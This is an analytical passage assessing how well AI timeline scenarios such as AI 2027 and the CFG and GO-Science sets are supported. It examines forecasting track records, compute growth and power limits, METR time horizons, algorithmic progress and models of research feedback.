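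Debate may not correct such errors. In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. Participants could earn money for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. After months of discussion, the median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A scenario writer who takes a value from such forecasts is therefore also choosing which group to believe, and that choice can change the value by a factor of about eight.

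The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now also questions a standing panel, and published the first results in November 2025. An advantage of a panel is that its short-term forecasts can be checked while it is still running. Such checks found errors in a different survey, which asked for forecasts for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81. They also expected AI companies to bring in about half the revenue that they actually did. Because respondents overestimated the score and underestimated revenue, making every forecast more cautious, or less, would not have corrected both errors.

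### Why nobody can check the most important forecasts

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasters of AGI cannot show that their methods work. AGI hasn't arrived by the definitions they use, so no forecast of its date has been proved right. They cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasters who succeed on short-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, may not do as well on a vaguely defined event decades away.

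Few outsiders test the influential models either, although titotal's review of the *AI 2027* models showed how much such a test can find.

Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip, but the semiconductor industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A prediction that AGI is near may attract money and talent that bring it nearer, or lead a government to slow it down. If AGI then arrives later than predicted, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have caused the delay.

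This affects Sarma and colleagues' ratings of the evidence, which are for consistency and independence, not predictive accuracy. They rate trends in compute, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. They give a low rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic effects.

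The low rating for specific dates fits the survey evidence well. The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates is more doubtful, because it depends on surveys, prediction markets and models being independent. Sarma and colleagues warn elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and so can make the same mistakes. Investors may also be reacting to the forecasts, which would make their spending only partly independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

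### How *AI 2027* has compared with events

Forecasters can partly make up for the lack of resolved forecasts by making predictions about the years before AGI. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analyst at the safety organisation Redwood Research put the chance of this at about 6 percent, and complained that Anthropic gave no intermediate predictions to check. *AI 2027*, by contrast, contains many dated claims about 2025 and 2026.

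In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's claims about 2025. For each numerical claim, it estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. Overall, progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score of 85 percent by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5 percent, up from 72 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
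| Company valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| Leading US company 3 to 9 months ahead of rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

At 65 percent of the pace, the scenario's takeoff would start about 32 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025 instead of 21, which moves the start from January 2027 to late 2027. After allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and staff, the project put the start in mid-2028.

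The 65 percent figure depends on how the grades are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, where the scenario did well, and a plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent. The project averaged by category instead because it considered compute less central to AI progress. This lowered the score, so the project probably wasn't deliberately flattering itself. But it also chose the predictions, interpreted the results and graded them.

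Some predictions were also easy to get right. The scenario had companies writing documents that specify how their models should behave, and the project acknowledges that companies were already doing this when the scenario came out. Claims about whether AI shares its developers' goals are harder to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can show a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong.

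In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted pace. This is not directly comparable with its earlier estimate, because the project had dropped some older predictions, including those about compute in late 2025 and benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow. The grades for AI's effect on research speed stayed low, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. They had therefore got a starting value wrong as well as a growth rate.

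The political and social predictions did worse in the August review. The scenario has China consolidating its AI projects and prioritizing the acquisition of compute in mid-2026, but the project saw no sign of either. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although the project, by its own account, may have picked a poor survey question to measure this. The project also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the scenario's leading company. These errors matter because the project's models leave out variables such as political reactions.

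The forecasters keep revising their dates, so anyone who copies one into a scenario should note when the forecast was made. For example, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The meaning of the forecasts has also changed. Since August 2026, they have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns. If a government or company now slows development, a late arrival won't be evidence against the forecasts.

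Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027* calls it remarkably accurate but lists some misses. Two events happened earlier than predicted: American chip export controls came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025. The predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. This record is a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously, but many people wrote about AI's future in 2021, and readers are more likely to hear about a scenario that did well.

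### What GO-Science changed after three years

GO-Science instead reviewed its 2023 scenarios and then replaced them. It explains that AI had become much more capable, investment and adoption had grown, and geopolitics had changed. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors' models, and American policy moved from safety towards growth.

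GO-Science decided that its critical uncertainties still captured the main questions. Apart from the changes to labour displacement and constraints, it mostly renamed them, for example from "safety" to "security". But it rewrote all the supporting evidence and every scenario. In its own judgement, then, its choice of variables had lasted much better than the values it assumed for them.

The scales have also changed. AI is already so common that a score of 1 for adoption in the 2026 set still means widespread use, so it shouldn't be compared with a 1 from 2023. In the 2023 scenario AI Disappoints, slow progress drove investors away. The 2026 set still has slow scenarios, but progress in them slows only after 2028. Moving the slowdown later is reasonable when events have ruled out the earlier date. But if every new edition did the same, readers should ask what evidence would persuade GO-Science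 to drop the idea.

### When a wrong value does no harm

In his interview with AXRP, Lifland defends detailed scenarios by arguing that although vague claims are more likely to be true, working through a specific case is valuable even if that case is unlikely. Suppose a ministry needs two years to set up a laboratory for testing AI systems. It reads a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027, realises that its laboratory would not be ready in time, and starts at once. If automation comes in 2029 instead, the ministry still made a good decision, even though the scenario's date was wrong.

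The defence fails if the decision depends on the value. If the ministry had been so sure of the 2027 date that it funded a one-year emergency team instead of the laboratory, it would have nothing in place in 2029. The defence also fails if every scenario in a set has the same wrong value. A planner who used Cotra's 30 percent for algorithmic progress in five otherwise different scenarios would have tested a policy only against slow progress.

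Authors can't use the defence selectively either. Kokotajlo now treats the pace of events relative to *AI 2027* as evidence about when AI will automate coding. The AI Futures Project calculates that 75 percent of the scenario's pace would put that automation in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier partly because of that calculation. This is a legitimate use of a scenario, and it tests the scenario better than most are tested. But using *AI 2027* this way makes it a forecast as well as a story, so its errors about China and public opinion should count as much as its success on revenue.

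## How well supported are assumptions about computing power?

Computing power has more data behind it than any other part of an AI scenario. Analysts can count it in operations, it has grown fairly steadily since 2010, and it depends on chips, data centres and power stations that must be built first. Scenario writers therefore often use it to set the pace of everything else. In the fastest scenario in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI matches remote workers by 2030 partly because developers keep scaling up pre-training (in which a model learns from a large body of data), post-training (in which it learns to do particular tasks well) and inference at the current pace or faster.

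### Four quantities called "compute"

Scenario writers use "computing power" to mean the size of the largest training run, the world's total stock of AI chips, the split of that stock between developing models and running them, or its distribution among companies and countries. These can change at very different rates.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard. If both trends continued, the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power would double every year. A share that started at 1 percent would reach 100 percent within seven years, so the largest run can't keep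 growing fivefold a year unless chip supply grows faster.

The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, written for *AI 2027*, separately projects growth in global compute (2.25-fold a year) and in the leading company's share of it (1.5-fold a year), so the company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year. The forecast sensibly runs only to December 2027, because if the share kept growing 1.5-fold a year, a company that started with a tenth of the world's compute would have all of it in under six years.

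The split of compute between uses is harder to observe because companies don't publish it. The AI Futures Project expects the leading company to use 35 percent of its compute for research experiments, 20 percent for generating training data and 5 to 10 percent for running AI researchers, and to shift compute away from pre-training and outside customers. The split matters because compute can be scarce for one use but not for another. In GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, for example, a shortage of compute slows AI progress after 2028, but compute does not limit adoption.

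Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates each world region's share of computing power up to 2031. It draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's forecast, which CFG also uses as an upper bound for its own projections. Because all three scenario projects depend on one set of compute estimates, their agreement doesn't amount to three separate pieces of evidence.

### How well measured is the growth in training runs?

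The long-term trend in training compute is much better measured than the recent one. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90 percent interval: 3.7 to 4.6). For the period after February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4-fold a year (1.5 to 11.8). Over five years, growth at the low end of that wider interval would multiply compute by about 8, and growth at the high end by about 230,000.

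Some of the uncertainty comes from the estimates for individual models, because developers of closed models often don't say how much compute they used. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI based its estimate on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a training run of 90 to 165 days. Its evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The low ends of both ranges give 3.6 million chip-days and the high ends give 16.5 million. That is a 4.6-fold difference, or almost a year's growth on the fivefold trend.

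To list models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest models known to have passed that threshold. This search could miss a large model that scored badly, which would make compute and capability look more closely related than they are.

A trend is easier to extend if we know what caused it. Computing power used for training has grown since 2018 mainly because of larger clusters of chips, followed by longer runs and better hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Larger clusters cost money, and Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly €150 billion on AI infrastructure in the first three quarters of 2024, according to figures cited by the Centre for Future Generations. But spending has grown much more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Capital spending by the largest technology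 firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while computing power that grows fivefold each year increases 25-fold in two years.

Developers will soon be unable to make up the difference with longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. Runs much longer than a year are unlikely, because a developer that waits that long misses out on better algorithms and chips. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach a year around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. A separate Epoch AI analysis put the economic limit at about nine months, which runs would reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers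 could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster, but that would require even more money and power.

### What could limit training runs by 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. It considered four limits, and calculated the one for power in two ways:

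| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Developers divide text into short pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training. A larger model needs more steps, and many of them have to happen one after another, so beyond some size, adding chips can't make the run finish in time.

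Power is likely to run short first. Epoch AI's calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a power demand of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

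Epoch AI estimated that one company could get 8 gigawatts for a single training run. It assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow 15 percent a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90, and that uses other than AI would take 60 of them. It guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and could put 80 percent of its share into one run. The estimate is sensitive to the growth rate because the 30 gigawatts is the difference between two larger numbers. Epoch AI considered growth of 10 to 30 percent achievable. At 10 percent, the same calculation gives the company about 3 gigawatts, half of what the run needs, and at 30 percent it gives about 35. Plans for 2024 and 2025 implied growth of 32 percent a year if builders finished on time, so the 15 percent assumption was probably cautious.

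These are estimates of what suppliers could support, not of what companies will buy. Epoch AI's study did not fully analyze investment decisions, although a run of this size would require hundreds of billions of dollars. A scenario writer who uses 2 × 10^29 FLOP as the expected value for 2030 is assuming that somebody will spend that much.

The estimated limit also conflicts with the fivefold trend. CFG's baseline for 2024 is Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Growing fivefold a year from there, training compute would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP before the end of 2028, so either the trend slows before 2030 or the limit is too low.

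*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts a much sharper change, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Six years' worth of scaling at the earlier pace would then take 20 to 25 years. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, its growth would fall to about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. The post also expects natural text to run out around the same time. Epoch AI is more optimistic about data, because images, video and audio could plausibly triple the supply and AI systems could generate more.

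The assumption that growth in computing power will slow is better supported, because the largest training run cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If it grew only as fast as supply, by a factor of 2.5 a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, it would reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030. That is a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates is feasible. A range between the two figures would suit a scenario in which investment continues. If investors withdrew, the value could be far lower, and past growth is little help in estimating how much lower.

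### What did CFG assume?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) assumes that computing power initially grows by at most 3.5-fold a year, which is below the four- to fivefold growth it cites in its own background evidence. CFG instead compares its rates with the 3.4-fold growth in *AI 2027*. Its rates are easier to defend than they first appear, because growth would be about 3.6-fold a year if training runs stopped getting longer.

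CFG then slows growth over time, because of the same four limits that Epoch AI studied. The slowing rates run from 0.7 in Plateau to 0.9 in Take-off. CFG describes them as "a decrease in growth rate over years", which allows more than one calculation. If the slowing rate s multiplies the whole growth factor g each year, total growth over five years is

g × gs × gs² × gs³ × gs⁴ = g⁵s¹⁰.

Alternatively, the slowing rate could apply only to the part of the growth factor above 1, so 2.5-fold growth (an increase of 1.5) would become 2.05-fold (an increase of 1.05).

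| Scenario group | Starting growth | Slowing rate | Five-year growth if the whole factor slows | Five-year growth if only the increase slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.8-fold | 18-fold |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 | 26-fold | 65-fold |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 | 71-fold | 129-fold |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 | 95-fold | 153-fold |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 | 183-fold | 256-fold |

The choice matters most in Plateau, where the results differ by a factor of more than six. The first calculation fits that story better because it makes the growth factor fall below 1 in the fourth year, 2028, so the largest training run is smaller than the year before. This is consistent with one of the Plateau endings, in which nobody trains a new large-scale model in 2028. CFG publishes a table of the resulting yearly rates, which is a better source for reusing its values than reconstructing them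 from the rule.

On the first calculation, compute grows 66 times as much in Take-off, CFG's fastest future, as in Plateau, its slowest. The different starting rates account for a factor of 5.4 and the different slowing rates for a factor of 12. Most of the difference therefore comes from the slowing rates, which have the least evidence behind them. CFG chose them to match its stories, while past data offer some guide to the starting rates.

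The stories don't always match the rule either. In the Take-off scenario of *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), flagship models have used more than 10^29 FLOP by 2028. The rule gives about 4 × 10^28 on either calculation, and even 3.5-fold growth with no slowing gives only 7 × 10^28. In the Plateau scenario, the largest public models of mid-2026 are more than 100 times the scale of GPT-4, and a company begins a training run five times larger in early 2027. That implies over 10^28 FLOP, but the rule gives between 2.5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^27 for that year. CFG lists several events that push compute off its trend, but neither of these runs is among them.

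Some of the gap in Take-off may exist because the 10^29 figure includes many rounds of training after pre-training, which might not all belong to one run. CFG sensibly tells readers to rely more on comparisons between scenarios than on single figures, so nobody should base a policy's compute threshold on them.

### Does more compute mean more capable AI?

Until 2025, OpenAI's models fitted the idea that a better model needs a much larger training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each generation of GPT was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. A GPT-5 on the same pattern would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training.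 Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

A scenario that measured capability by the largest training run would therefore have got the direction of change wrong for OpenAI in 2025. Compute may still have mattered, because the estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Total research compute may be the better parameter for a scenario, although outsiders know even less about it than about training runs.

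AI progress can also accelerate without faster growth in training compute. According to Globaia's summary of METR's work, METR ruled out such growth as a cause of the recent acceleration. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the case of GPT-5. Better algorithms are one obvious alternative explanation, and estimating how fast they improve requires separate evidence.

Growth in training compute is becoming harder to track. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 is now out, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction because there is no public estimate of the model's compute. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok 3. Another year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. There are no public estimates for the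 closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest runs have stopped growing or companies have stopped revealing enough to estimate them.

### Which values are measured?

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| The largest known runs grew four- to sixfold a year | Measured, using estimates for individual models |
| The computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year | Measured for the past; extending it is a judgement |
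| A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is feasible by 2030 | Modelled, with judged shares of power and chips |
| How a leading company divides its compute | Judged |
| CFG's starting growth rates | Stipulated, with past trends and *AI 2027* as guides |
| CFG's slowing rates | Stipulated to match the stories |
| A larger training run gives a more capable model | Measured as a broad past tendency; unreliable for comparing individual models |

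## How well supported are assumptions about the speed of AI progress?

Growth in training compute explains only part of how quickly AI improves, so a scenario also needs assumptions about how fast AI systems become more capable, how fast algorithms improve, and whether AI that does AI research will speed up both. The last assumption has the weakest evidence and the largest effect on the results of timeline models.

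### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI model should succeed half the time. METR times people on software tasks and runs each model about eight times on each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

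ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50 percent.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR published results from a harder set of tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks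 that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The projected horizon depends heavily on which of the two doubling times is used. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon after two more years would be about 11 working weeks if it doubled every seven months, or about two working years if it doubled every 3.6 months.

Individual measurements are too noisy to settle which pace is right. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. A rise from three hours to 12 in six months means a doubling every three months, but if the true value was five hours, the doubling time was about eight months, and if it was 66 hours, about six weeks. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that could show the limit of its abilities. Claude Mythos Preview then scored "at least" 16 hours, which was at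 the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as *estimated* to take people far longer than the old ones. The longest task times on METR's scale therefore probably depend on judgement as well as on measured times.

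A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a second-hand summary of METR's Frontier Risk Report, gives public frontier models of early 2026 a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 1.5 hours. Those values imply a β of about 0.46 in the formula above, which puts the horizon for 99 percent success at 44 seconds. That last figure is not reliable, because it lies far from the two points used to fit the curve, but it shows that the 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to work that must not fail. Metavert also reports that reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

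METR's tasks are unusually well defined. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human timings came from a very small and biased sample, and that its tasks are too contrived to be very informative about real work. METR had already listed several differences from real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents interfere, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure is almost uninformative, because a rise from minutes to many hours on one kind of task is still a large change. But the restriction to tasks a computer can score is a serious limitation for forecasts of automated research. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

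### What does the Epoch Capabilities Index add?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, and it estimates both from all the scores together. Two models that never took the same test can therefore be compared, as long as other models link the tests they did take. ECI points have no natural unit. Naam cites a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, so a doubling every 3.6 months would correspond to about 17 points a year.

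Epoch AI used four metrics to test whether progress had sped up since 2023. Three of them, the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, showed strong evidence that it had. The best fit used two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

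The data support a scenario in which AI improves faster than it did in 2023, but they do not establish whether the pace is still rising, as a scenario of runaway progress requires. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fit any single metric well, as did a steeper straight line, so it could not determine a growth rate. The ECI is also not a fully independent check on the time horizon, because benchmarks in general favour work with clear answers.

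### Do the gains carry over to real research?

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published success rates for AI agents on its researchers' own tasks. Naam uses these figures to argue that the famous charts of AI progress badly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80 percent success inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and tasks of about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

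METR expected some gap, because an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR used. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

Naam's claim about growth depends on the level of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two bands of task length. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the middle of each band gives a rough horizon for each month:

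| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80 percent values lie well outside the data. Still, the calculation suggests that agents became much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 50 percent trend is more relevant if researchers check everything an agent produces, and the 80 percent trend is more relevant if AI runs a research programme unattended.

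A task's length may not even be the best guide to whether agents can do it. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those for launching one, and 25 percent of those for writing code to serve models to users. A scenario in which all four-hour tasks are automated in the same year does not account for these differences.

### Why do estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much?

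Cotra assumed a 1.3-fold gain a year, and the later retrospective found a gain of about threefold. The rate is higher still in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have made training 33 times faster since May 2024. Over roughly two years, that is a five- to sixfold gain a year.

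These figures describe different things. The speedrun has a fixed target that people can concentrate on, and some tricks that help a tiny model may do nothing for a large one. A method can also save little compute at small scale but a great deal at large scale. Measuring such a gain directly would require training a model by the old method at today's largest scale, which would cost far too much.

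Catch-up progress also differs from progress at the frontier. Suppose that the first model to reach some level of ability took 10^26 FLOP, and that a year later another developer reaches the same level with 10^25. Catch-up progress was tenfold, but the second developer may have trained its model on the first model's answers, a shortcut that cannot produce a model better than every existing one. In the same year, the best new model might match what the old methods would have achieved with three times the compute, which would make frontier progress threefold. Scenarios about how soon open-weight models match today's leaders should use the catch-up rate, and scenarios about when AGI arrives should use the frontier rate.

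### When does progress feed on itself?

Economists describe the feedback with a simple equation. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the research input, meaning the work that goes into improving algorithms. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^k.

The exponent b describes how much harder further improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones. The exponent k describes how much extra progress extra research brings. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

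(dA/dt) / A = A^(−b) × R^k.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research rises in proportion to algorithm quality, so R = cA for some constant c. The growth rate becomes c^k × A^(k−b). If k is greater than b, this rate rises as A rises. If k equals b, the rate is constant and growth stays exponential. If k is less than b, the rate falls as A rises, even though AI does all the research.

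If k exceeds b by only 0.15, each doubling of A takes 10 percent less time than the one before. *AI 2027* assumed the same pattern for the time horizon.

History offers a way to estimate the ratio of k to b. While research input grew at a steady rate n because companies hired people and bought chips, efficiency would have settled at a steady growth rate g = (k/b) × n. So k/b = g/n, with both rates expressed as logarithms. If research input doubled every year, which is an invented figure, the estimates of efficiency growth above would give:

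| Growth in efficiency each year | k/b | If AI did all the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.4 | Growth slows |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | Growth accelerates |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | Growth accelerates |

Disagreement over algorithmic efficiency therefore leads to disagreement over feedback. The assumed growth rate of research input matters just as much. If that input had tripled every year instead of doubling, threefold growth in efficiency would put k/b at exactly 1.

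*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two loops that the equation combines. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which then does research. The combined strength of the two loops is what matters. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors say the most uncertain link is how much an increase in capability raises the rate of algorithmic progress. They call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to feedback strong enough for fully autonomous growth.

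It is a strong assumption that R rises in step with A. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let the same chips supply more AI research from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. If a model cannot choose a good research direction, making it cheaper to run does not remove the need for somebody who can. The Decoder reports a mild case of this at Anthropic, where AI now writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck.

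### Could a shortage of compute stop the feedback?

Research on AI needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. A standard way to describe this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

L is cognitive labour, from people or AI, and E is the compute available for experiments. The elasticity σ measures how easily one can replace the other. The equal weights of one half are only for illustration. If both inputs start at 1 and only labour grows, research input rises as follows:

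| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps research however many AI researchers a company runs. The feedback condition now requires k multiplied by labour's share in producing research to exceed b, and that share shrinks as labour becomes plentiful. At the most favourable ratio in the earlier table, 2.6, acceleration would end once labour had grown by about 60 percent if σ is 0.5, or about sixfold if σ is 0.8.

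The outcome then depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute in AI research, which nobody has established reliably. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that accounted for the growing scale of state-of-the-art models. The second model reflects the idea that an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one, so useful experiments need more compute as state-of-the-art models grow.

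The second model seems closer to how developers test ideas meant for their largest models, although plenty of useful work also happens at small scale. Neither estimate is strong evidence, because the data cover only four companies over ten years, all before AI did much of the research. Scenario writers can defend either assumption and should say which one they use.

### What did METR find at Anthropic?

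The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR had 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

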